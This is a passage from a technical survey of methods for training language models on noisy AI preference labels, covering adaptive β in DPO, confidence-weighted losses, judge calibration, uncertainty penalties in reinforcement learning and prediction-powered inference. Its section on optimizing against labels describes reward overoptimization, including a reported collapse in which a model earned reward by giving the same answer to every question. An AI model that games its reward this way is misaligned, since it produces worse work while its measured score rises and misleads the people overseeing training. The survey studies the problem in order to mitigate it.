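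Chance may account for part of the gain. When Wu and colleagues replaced the running average with constants from 0 to 10, the win rate varied between 53.2% and 56.8% with no clear pattern, which suggests that differences of two or three points could be noise.

With one of those constants, the formula can also make β negative. Every gap is 0 at the start of training, so with M₀ = 10 and α = 0.6, β would be −0.5. A negative β trains the model to prefer the rejected response, yet this run reached 56.8%. The code may therefore have a lower limit on β that the formula lacks, or the run may have used a much smaller α.

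### What a separate β does to four pairs

A small batch shows why the pair formula is risky. Suppose M₀ is 0.5, α is 1, and four pairs have gaps of 2.5, 0.5, 0 and −1. The average gap is also 0.5, so the batch β stays at 0.1. The pull is how strongly a pair widens the difference between its two responses, multiplied here by 100.

| Reward gap | Pull with β = 0.1 | Pair's own β | Pull with its own β |
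|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 7.3 | −0.05 | −1.9 |

A lower β lets the model move further from the reference, but it also weakens each pair's pull on the model. Wu and colleagues want the model to learn more aggressively from pairs like the one with a gap of 0, but for now that pair pulls half as hard as before.

The pair with a gap of −1 now trains the model against its label. This makes the gap more negative, which lowers the pair's β further. Reversing the label might help if it was wrong, but a correct label on a difficult pair is reversed too. A batch average is much less likely to fall low enough to make β negative, though Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that it can.

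### Weighting pairs by an annotator's confidence

Afzali and colleagues' method, CW-PO, keeps β fixed and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. A small model first learns from human labels, usually for 30% of the pairs. It scores each response, and the gap between two scores determines p, the probability that the higher-scoring response is better. The small model then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger student model trains on them with weights of 2p − 1, the form that minimizes variance in the averaging example. The small model doesn't change while the student trains.

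Afzali and colleagues tested other ways of turning the score gap into a weight. The table applies each formula to the easy and hard labels of the running example, whose score gaps would be 2.94 and 0.62. The last column gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three preference datasets. Each result is the percentage of responses that a separate reward model scored above those from the student before preference training.

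| Weight | Easy label | Hard label | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p − 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| p | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.4 |
| Score gap, at most 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 68.4 |
| One-fifth of the score gap, at most 1 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 70.1 |

The two formulas that treat easy and hard labels most alike did worst, and the one that treats them most differently came second. This matches the theory, where the best ratio is 3. But each result comes from a single training run, and the annotator's real score gaps may be very different from those in the example.

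CW-PO also did better than filtering. Over six combinations of student and dataset, it averaged 72.3, compared with 68.5 for training on the most confident 30% of labels and 67.5 for the most confident 40%. Much of the lead over the 30% filter comes from Qwen2.5-7B on the helpfulness data, where CW-PO scored 70.8 and the filter 58.7. Without that combination, the lead falls from 3.8 points to 2.1.

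### Did the weights cause the gain?

Comparing CW-PO with WS-DPO, the main unweighted baseline, doesn't isolate the effect of the weights because the two methods use different annotators. On average, WS-DPO's annotator agreed with human labels 54.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for CW-PO's. Any advantage for CW-PO could therefore come from better labels.

Afzali and colleagues also trained students on all of CW-PO's labels with equal weights. The six results average 63.8, which would put the benefit of weighting at 8.5 points. However, the weighted and unweighted results may come from different sets of runs. On the combined HH-RLHF data, two sets of results report very different scores for students trained on human labels:

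| Set of results and labels | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First set: human labels | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| First set: annotator's labels, equal weights | 65.9 | 63.2 |
| First set: most confident 30% | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Second set: human labels | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Second set: annotator's labels, weights of 2p − 1 | 69.9 | 75.2 |

We can't tell from these results whether weighting beats filtering, because the answer depends on how the scores are compared. Weighting had the higher scores, but filtering did better when each method was compared with the human-label result in its own set. Filtering gained 3.3 points for OPT and 9.5 for Qwen, while weighting lost 1.6 for OPT and gained 4.1 for Qwen. Weighting also beat equal weights for only one of the two students. Subtracting a baseline from a single run is a crude adjustment.

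The score may also be a poor measure of label quality. On HH-RLHF, WS-DPO's annotator agreed with human labels only about 52% of the time, yet its students averaged 61.2 with OPT models and 68.1 with Qwen models, slightly above the 59.9 and 67.3 of students trained on human labels. This may be because each student first learned to imitate the responses that its own labels preferred, so poor labels could produce a weaker starting model, which is easier to beat.

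Robust DPO offers another comparison, because Afzali and colleagues combined it with the same weights. The table averages results over three datasets.

| Labels | OPT-13B, DPO | OPT-13B, robust DPO | Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.4 | 56.3 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| WS-DPO's annotator, equal weights | 57.9 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| CW-PO's annotator, weights of 2p − 1 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 75.6 | 77.3 |

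The global correction didn't help on its own, but it added about two points when the pairs also had separate weights. Weighting reduces the influence of the most doubtful labels, and a single low flip rate may describe the remaining errors better. This explanation is a guess, and each result again comes from a single run. Afzali and colleagues report a spread, but they calculated it from three parts of the test set, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

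### Weights from a reward model

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) is the most direct challenge to β-DPO, because it aims for the same effect with a separate weight for each pair. It first trains a reward model on the preference data. Let h be the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. The weight on the pair's DPO loss is

w = σ(c·h)/σ(h) if h is above −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

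The coefficient c depends on the size of h. It is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for pairs whose scores differ by more than the threshold τ. Rho proves that with a perfect reward model, the target for a close pair is c times the reward model's gap. When c is 4, the target is therefore the same as if β were divided by 4 for that pair alone.

The weights are more complicated than a reversal of CW-PO's, although Rho describes the method as amplifying hard pairs and dampening easy ones. The table uses the maximum c of 4 and the τ of 7 from Rho's experiments. The minimum c of 0 and the moderately sharp transition between the two c values are assumptions.

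| Reward model's gap, h | Weight in MADPO | Weight if uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (clearly agrees with the label) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 (slightly disagrees) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| −3 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| −10 (strongly disagrees) | 1 | about 7,500 |

MADPO gives a close pair extra weight only if the reward model's ranking matches the label. If the ranking contradicts the label by a small margin, the weight falls towards 0, so MADPO also discounts many labels that are probably wrong. If the margin is large, the weight returns to 1, which keeps training stable but leaves the suspected error in place. This kind of contradiction can't arise in CW-PO, because its annotator supplies both the label and the confidence. Easy pairs get the most weight in CW-PO but less than full weight in MADPO.

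Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of summaries with human labels. Gemini 3 Flash judged each comparison in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. Rho's method had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 30.9 to 35.0 points against ordinary DPO. Against β-DPO, the rate was 2.2 to 11.3 points, depending on how much randomness the models used when writing. Rho tuned both methods on separate validation data. Rho acknowledges that its results cover only one model family and one task.

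In an ablation, changing the weights of close pairs alone gave a net win rate of 80% to 83% against the original model. Changing the weights of easy pairs alone gave 48% to 52%, and ordinary DPO gave 42% to 45%. Rho concludes that learning more aggressively from close pairs matters most. But the close-pair version also gives almost no weight to labels that the reward model's scores mildly contradict, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from emphasizing close pairs and how much from ignoring suspected errors.

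### A pair weight that uses the whole batch

GAPO, by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, sets a separate weight for each pair but uses a batch to measure it. The method builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. A pair's margin is the difference between these values for its two responses. Each training step works as follows:

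1. The code finds the small change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the average margin in the batch.
2. It makes that change temporarily and measures how far each pair's margin falls. This drop is Γ.
3. It restores the parameters and updates the model, giving each pair a weight of β·σ(γ − βΓ), where γ is a constant.

GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply, and it keeps every weight between 0 and β. Like the pair version of β-DPO, it takes its signal from the model being trained.

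Cho and colleagues tested the weights by flipping 20% of the labels at random. After one pass through the data, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight than clean ones on average, which lowers the effective noise rate only from 20% to 17.2%. Dropping the lowest-weighted fifth would mostly remove good data, because about 70% of its labels were correct.

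In the main tests, the models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset built from GPT-4's ratings of responses, so the results are more relevant to AI preference labels than those of β-DPO or MADPO. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, was 34.5 ± 0.7% with GAPO and 31.4 ± 1.4% with SimPO over three training runs. GAPO takes about twice as long per step, but training SimPO for twice as long raised its result only to 33.0%, compared with 35.7% for GAPO in the same test.

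Cho and colleagues also compared GAPO with Dr. DPO, an earlier method for noisy preference labels. They trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences and flipped some labels, either at random or according to response length. The table gives the percentage of test pairs the model ranked correctly.

| Flipped labels | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 40%, random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
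| 20%, by length | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 40%, by length | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Under random flips, GAPO led Dr. DPO by a point or less. Under length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, while GAPO did better than ordinary DPO at a 20% flip rate and no better at 40%. The weights may not explain all of GAPO's advantage, because GAPO also corrects for length and the other two methods don't. A comparison with SimPO under the same flips would separate the effect of the weights from that of the length correction.

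The most useful result for choosing a level comes from varying how many pairs share the temporary change in step 1. With one pair at a time, GAPO's win rate without the length adjustment was 35.7%. It rose to 37.2% with four pairs and 38.7% with eight, then fell to 36.5% with sixteen. SimPO reached 34.8%. Each pair had its own weight throughout, so most of the gain over SimPO with eight pairs depended on measuring the weights against a shared standard. These appear to be single runs, although results for the best setting varied by only about half a point between seeds.

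Another ablation kept the form of GAPO's weights but replaced Γ with the size of each pair's own gradient. The length-controlled win rate was 33.5%, compared with 32.1% for SimPO and 35.7% for GAPO, so a signal measured on each pair alone produced less than half of GAPO's improvement over SimPO.

### Why the results conflict

The methods differ in several ways at once, so any explanation has to be an inference from incomplete comparisons.

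| Pair setting | Source of the signal | Limits on the setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO, pair version | Model in training | None in the formula | Worse than fixed and batch β |
| β-DPO's pair rule with a reward model | Fixed reward model | None in the formula | Worse than fixed and batch β |
| CW-PO | Fixed annotator | 0 to 1 | Better than filtering, but possibly from different runs |
| MADPO | Fixed reward model | 0 to about 1.4 in the example | Better than batch β |
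| GAPO | Model in training | 0 to β | Better than SimPO |

One possible explanation is that a fixed outside signal is safer than one from the model being trained, because that model can reinforce its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested part of this idea by combining their β rule with SimPO and taking the gaps from a fixed reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

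| Reward model | Fixed β | Pair β | Batch β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 44.7 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| ArmoRM | 53.7 | 49.1 | 54.9 |

The pair setting still came last, so an outside signal isn't enough to make it work, and GAPO's results suggest it isn't necessary either. A fixed signal can also become outdated. When Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write new responses during training, CW-PO scored 55.1 on HH-RLHF and WS-DPO scored 56.3, while training with a dedicated reward model reached 85.3. The annotators had learned from older responses that looked quite different from the new ones.

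Limits on the setting fit the overall pattern better. All three methods with bounded weights had reported gains, while the unbounded pair β lost in every comparison. Rho also tested a cap directly, by reversing the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large gaps. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to those of ordinary DPO with it. This test changed only the cap, but it measured stability, not the quality of the trained model. It was also deliberately extreme, with the usual limits on gradient size switched off.

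The ArmoRM result is harder to explain this way. ArmoRM also ranked the responses, so the labelled winner should nearly always have the higher score, and negative gaps, which reverse a pair's effect on the model, should be rare. Yet setting β for each pair still scored 4.6 points lower than using a fixed β. A few very high values of β might have caused this, or β may be less suitable to vary between pairs than a weight, because it also changes how far the model moves before a pair stops affecting it.

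A third possibility is that the settings change the average size of the training steps, but a lower average weight is unlikely to explain much by itself. In the four-pair example, separate values of β cut the total pull by about three-quarters, although their average was still 0.1. But the experiments with β-DPO, CW-PO and MADPO all used Adam or a close variant, which cancels any constant factor in the gradient. Adam doesn't cancel changes from one batch to the next, or changes in how much each pair counts relative to the others. Dividing the weights by their average in each batch, as batch inverse-variance weighting does in regression, would remove most of the variation between batches, but none of these studies compares results with and without that step.

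A clearer test would train the same model on the same AI preference labels in four ways: with a fixed β, a batch β, a pair β limited to between half and twice the base value, and pair weights with the same average in every batch. For now, the batch β adds the least overhead of the adaptive options, because it uses numbers that DPO already computes. Bounded pair weights have stronger results, but they require a trained annotator, a reward model or roughly twice the training time.

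## What makes confidence weights fail?

Confidence weights fail when wrong labels have high confidence, when a judge's bias also raises its confidence, when a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and when a large network fits every label regardless of its weight. Confident errors and shared bias are most harmful with per-example weighting because they directly affect each weight. A single discount for a whole label source is less affected by these problems, but it becomes outdated when the source or its inputs change.

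### Confident errors after post-training

Training a pretrained base model on instructions and preferences to turn it into an assistant tends to make its confidence less trustworthy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. The table covers answers with at least 95% confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers.

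| Model | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

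A developer who applied a 0.95 cut-off to the tuned Qwen3-8B and trusted its confidence would expect at most 5% of the kept labels to be wrong, but 26% are. The cut-off would still help, since 62% of the model's answers overall were wrong. Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of that increase reflects a general rise in confidence, because confident correct answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common.

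They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but their counts suggest that the prompt format matters at least as much. In a separate test on three models, removing the chat formatting from the prompts eliminated about half of the additional confident errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. A developer who measures a teacher's calibration should therefore use exactly the prompt that will produce the labels.

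Many of these errors persist when the teacher is asked again. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently got wrong, and for 68% of the errors the same false answer came back repeatedly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones.

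The training method also affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods and found that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The DPO result is plausible because training on a hard preference label never stops pushing the two responses apart. But the rejected responses in that experiment were random wrong options or empty text, which are much easier to reject than a typical losing response.

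### Token probabilities, stated confidence and new inputs

A developer can read confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on the other. The confidence that small models state is often useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence is usually less reliable than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning.

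*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports the opposite result for an AI judge that compared 490 pairs of responses. Across five confidence bands, the judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual win rate by 0.12 on average, and its token probabilities differed by 0.27. Even the stated probabilities would sometimes make poor weights. When the judge gave response A a probability between 60% and 80%, averaging 69%, A won only 46% of the time. The formula 2p − 1 would give those labels an average weight of 0.38, although they were no better than chance.

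These results may conflict partly because researchers measure calibration differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers. The average over five bands, for example, gives a band with few pairs as much weight as a band with many.

Calibration also changes with the inputs. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) tested judges on JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs, and RewardBench, where the judges are usually right. It compared three measures of confidence: the judge's stated confidence, the share of ten votes that went to the most common verdict, and a probe. The probe is a linear version of the trust scorer from the weak-to-strong experiments, applied to the judge's activations and trained on a third dataset. The table gives the calibration errors.

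| Judge | Stated, JudgeBench | Stated, RewardBench | Votes, JudgeBench | Votes, RewardBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Probe, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.045 | 0.224 | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.007 | 0.259 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.190 |

The J1 judge's stated confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench and very poorly calibrated on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that overconfidence goes unnoticed on easy data. A judge that always states 95% confidence has no calibration error if it is right 95% of the time, but an error of 0.25 if it is right 70% of the time. The probe, by contrast, is too cautious on easy pairs.

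If all the confidence values are inflated but keep their order, a fixed cut-off or a weight of 2p − 1 goes wrong, while a rule that keeps the most confident half of each batch still selects the same examples. Global settings can also go out of date, for example during reinforcement learning, where the responses to be judged change with every update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for other models' responses, because even moderate changes in those rates can materially distort the results.

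### How often whole models guess

Models differ so much in how they handle gaps in their knowledge that a separate discount for each label source can be informative. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and lets models decline questions. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

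Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The hallucination rate can be converted into a noise rate for the questions a model attempts. The figure below for Claude's correct answers is inferred from its overall score, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

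| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |

If a developer combined factual labels from Argon and Opus 5.5, equal weights would ignore a fivefold difference in noise. But the ranking could reverse if the format required an answer to every question, because Argon would have to guess on the half it now declines, and Opus 5.5 gets more questions right. A model's discount is therefore valid only for the format in which the developer measured it.

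The rate also has to be measured again for each new model version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so a discount based on the older model would have been far too severe for the newer one.

### When the bias raises the confidence

A bias that many labels share can affect both the verdict and the confidence in it. Suppose a judge compares longer responses with shorter ones. The longer response is better half the time overall, but the strength of the evidence varies across the four equally common cases in the table. The judge's log-odds in favour of the longer response are always 1 too high but otherwise correct.

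| True chance that the longer response is better | Judge's probability | Verdict | Weight, 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 95% | Longer | 0.91 |
| 62% | 82% | Longer | 0.64 |
| 38% | 62% | Longer | 0.24 |
| 12% | 27% | Shorter | 0.46 |

The longer response wins 75% of the verdicts, and a uniform discount leaves that share unchanged. With weights of 2p − 1, verdicts for the longer response have 79% of the total weight. Keeping only verdicts with at least 0.8 confidence raises the share to 100%, because no verdict for a shorter response meets that threshold. Soft labels do better here, giving the longer response an average probability of 67%, but they are still biased.

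A uniform discount on the judge's labels can weaken the bias if the training set also contains trusted labels, because the trusted labels then have more relative weight. With equal numbers of each, the longer response would win 62.5% of the time without a discount, and would still win 58% of the time if the judge's labels had half the weight.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes such biases as miscalibration within a group. It defines the bias for a group g as the largest value, over several confidence bands I, of

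|average of (Y − f) for pairs in g with f in I|

where Y is 1 if people prefer the first response and 0 otherwise, and f is the judge's probability that they do. In the example, the judge is overconfident when it picks the longer response and underconfident when it picks the shorter one, where its confidence is 73% and the true figure is 88%. Good overall calibration can hide such errors. The paper proves that a judge that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong by up to 50 percentage points on a group that makes up a fifth of the pairs.

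Separate settings for each group are the natural defence if the developer knows which groups to check. If the calibration method takes the group as an input, such as which response is longer, the paper's bound on the remaining bias depends only on how closely the method fits the checked labels. If nobody has identified the bias, the method has to detect the pattern of errors from a numerical representation of the text, and no guarantee is possible if that representation captures neither the group nor the errors.

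### When a model optimizes against its labels

The errors in a fixed set of labels don't change during training. In reinforcement learning, however, the model being trained, or policy, keeps writing new responses, and training favours those that the reward model scores highly. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 1.8 on average, or by about 3.2 if there are 1,000 responses. The policy therefore learns to write responses that are overrated on average, even if the reward model's errors cancel out over ordinary responses.

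The result is reward overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Ye and colleagues saw an extreme case, a collapse in which the model earned rewards by giving the same answer to every question. A global discount only slows overoptimization down. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the policy moves in the same direction but less far.

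Earlier methods lowered each response's reward according to its own uncertainty, which they measured as the disagreement between several reward models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, proposed a penalty on the policy's whole distribution of responses. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one reward model. The final layer of that model represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers, e, and computes the reward as a weighted sum, φ·e. The training data leave a range of plausible values for φ. A response's uncertainty is

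U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where M summarizes the training examples and b sets the width of the range. U is small for responses that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones.

A per-sample penalty uses the worst plausible φ for each response separately, even if no single φ could be the worst for all of them. AdvPO uses the one φ that is worst for the policy's average response. Suppose two equally common responses have e = (1, 1) and e = (1, −1), M is the identity matrix and b is 1. Each has an uncertainty of 1.41, so the average per-sample penalty is 1.41. The average response is (1, 0), and its penalty is only 1, because an error in the second component of φ would raise one reward and lower the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is generally less pessimistic than a per-sample penalty.

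The full version of AdvPO also compares the policy's responses with reference responses, such as good answers written by people, and penalizes only the uncertainty in the difference. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages, as judged by GPT-4 and human annotators. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Opponent | References | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no uncertainty penalty | No | 31–20 | 75–18 |
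| PPO, no uncertainty penalty | Yes | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Per-sample penalty, same uncertainty measure | No | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Per-sample penalty, three smaller reward models | Yes | 38–21.5 | 76–19 |
| AdvPO without references | No | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but the results don't show that a distribution-wide penalty is better than a per-sample one. On summaries, full AdvPO beat the version without references by more than it beat the per-sample penalty, so the references may explain much of its lead. On dialogue, the same indirect comparison slightly favours AdvPO without references over the per-sample penalty. The per-sample method that used references had a weaker measure of uncertainty. A fair test would give a per-sample penalty both the references and AdvPO's measure of uncertainty.

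The choice of uncertainty measure mattered. When both methods used per-sample penalties without references, Zhang and colleagues' measure beat the three smaller reward models by 64–26 on summaries and 39.5–31 on dialogue. In a separate test, a larger reward model stood in for human preferences. During PPO training, the larger model's score eventually fell while the smaller model's kept rising, and Zhang and colleagues' measure generally grew as the two scores diverged. On summaries, disagreement between the three smaller models was negatively correlated with that gap, so a penalty based on it would have tended to shrink when it should have grown.

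### When the weights fade

Even accurate weights can lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that the weights ended up having no effect on large networks trained with weighted cross-entropy and no regularization. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss.

To illustrate the mechanism in a simplified case, suppose a network fits each label with its own parameter, and the loss on a label is w·exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the network favours that label. Cross-entropy behaves almost the same way once m is large. If the margin starts at 0 and gradient descent takes very small steps, the margin after training time t is log(1 + wt). The table uses the best weights from the running example, 0.9 for easy labels and 0.3 for hard ones.

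| Training time, t | Margin, weight 0.9 | Margin, weight 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 3.43 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.11 | 8.01 | 1.1 |

The difference between the margins never exceeds log 3, or about 1.1, while both margins keep growing, so the relative effect of the weights shrinks. When examples share parameters, a linear classifier that can separate the training data converges to the boundary with the largest minimum margin. Wang and colleagues explain that weights can't move that boundary because a weight of 3 is equivalent to including the example three times, and extra copies of a point don't change its distance from the boundary. The same applies to a global weight on machine-generated labels relative to trusted ones, if the network eventually fits both.

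Their remedy is a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/mᵅ for large margins m. In the simplified case with α = 1, the ratio between the two margins settles at the cube root of 3, about 1.44, instead of falling towards 1. This fits their finding that, with uneven classes, the best weights are roughly the cube of the usual ones. In their theoretical setting, the test error approaches 0 as the amount of data grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one in eight. In experiments on two image datasets, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percentage points.

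Those experiments corrected for uneven groups, not wrong labels, and the new loss is a less complete remedy for label noise. A network trained with it for long enough still fits every label that has a positive weight, including the wrong ones, but with smaller margins for labels with lower weights.

Removing a label avoids the problem, because the network no longer has to fit it. Giving the label a weight of 0.01 only delays the problem. In the simplified case, the network reaches any given margin on that label after 100 times as much training as on a label with a weight of 1. Soft labels also keep their effect, because their targets are less than certain, whereas a weight of 0.3 on a hard label does not affect the final prediction.

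Stopping early helps because the effect of the weights fades during training, which is also why the ratio in the table is highest at the start. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that weights keep their effect when training includes regularization. Fine-tuning a language model often takes only one or a few passes through the data, so the effect may not have time to fade. Indirect support comes from Huang and colleagues, who added a limit on margins to DPO. The limit stayed inactive during standard training on well-supported preferences but took effect when training continued longer on unsupported answers. Developers can check their own runs by comparing the student's confidence in low-weight and high-weight labels at the end of training, relative to its confidence in similar labels that it never trained on.

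## How can a small set of trusted labels decide the level?

With a trusted set, a developer can measure how reliable the machine labels are, overall and in each group, and weight them accordingly. A few dozen checked labels can reveal a large difference in reliability between two groups. Detecting a small difference takes hundreds or thousands, but separate weights help little in that case. Trusted labels can also correct errors that no weighting removes, such as a bias that all the machine labels share.

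### Correcting the average of the machine labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a few trusted ones. It averages the machine labels, measures their average error on the trusted set and subtracts that error. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with using either source alone, using simulated ratings of a question-answering system. People would accept 73.3% of the system's answers, but an AI judge accepts only 70%. With 5,000 ratings from the judge, the estimate is precise but centers on 70% instead of 73.3%. With 100 human ratings, the estimate is unbiased but has a range of 65% to 82%.

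Suppose people accept 76 of those 100 answers and the judge accepts 73. The judge is 3 points too strict on this sample, so PPI raises the judge's overall figure from 70% to 73%. The 100 answers happened to be slightly better than usual, which raised both counts, but subtracting one count from the other removes most of that effect.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the machine labels:

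θ̂ = Ȳ + λ·(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here Ȳ is the average true label on the n trusted inputs, f̄_n is the average machine label on the same inputs, and f̄_N is the average machine label on the N unchecked inputs. At λ = 0 the estimate does not use the machine labels, and at λ = 1 it includes the full correction.

If the trusted inputs are a random sample from the same population, f̄_N and f̄_n have the same expected value, however bad the machine labels are. Their difference averages 0, and so does λ times that difference, so λ has no effect on bias. It does affect variance, which is lowest at

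λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N)·Var(f)]

When N is much larger than n, this is the slope of a regression of the true labels on the machine labels. The developer can estimate it from the trusted set.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, creating the machine labels by adding one of three amounts of noise to the true values. With little noise, the tuned estimate behaved like λ = 1, and with a lot of noise it behaved like λ = 0. With the middle amount, it clearly beat both. This follows from the formula. When the noise is as large as the natural variation in the true values, λ = 0 and λ = 1 give about the same variance, and λ = 0.5 gives half as much.

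The weight λᵤ in FixMatch has no such correction, so raising it pulls the student towards the errors in the pseudo-labels. PPI also corrects errors that all labels share. In the earlier example, a preference for longer answers added 0.1 to every weighted average. The same 0.1 appears in the judge's average error on the trusted set, so PPI with λ = 1 subtracts it. The 0.1 also cancels at other values of λ, because it raises f̄_N and f̄_n equally.

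### One λ or two in the running example

When the two chatbots in the running example are evenly matched and machine labels are plentiful, the best λ is the reliability a. This is 0.6 for the whole set, or 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones. The table gives the value of 100 checked labels under each choice.

| Use of the machine labels | λ | Equivalent number of checked labels |
|---|---|---|
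| Ignore them | 0 | 100 |
| Full correction | 1 | 125 |
| One tuned value | 0.6 | 156 |
| One value for each half | 0.9 and 0.3 | 182 |
| One value for each half, with 31 checks on easy questions and 69 on hard ones | 0.9 and 0.3 | 207 |

Using separate values of λ gives a 16% gain over using a single one, and moving checks to the hard half adds another 14%. Unlike the reliability weights in the earlier section, these estimates stay unbiased even if A does better on one kind of question, as long as each half is weighted in proportion to its size.

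### From an average to a training loss

The same correction works on a training loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, combine three averages:

L = (loss on machine labels, all inputs) − (loss on machine labels, trusted inputs) + (loss on true labels, trusted inputs)

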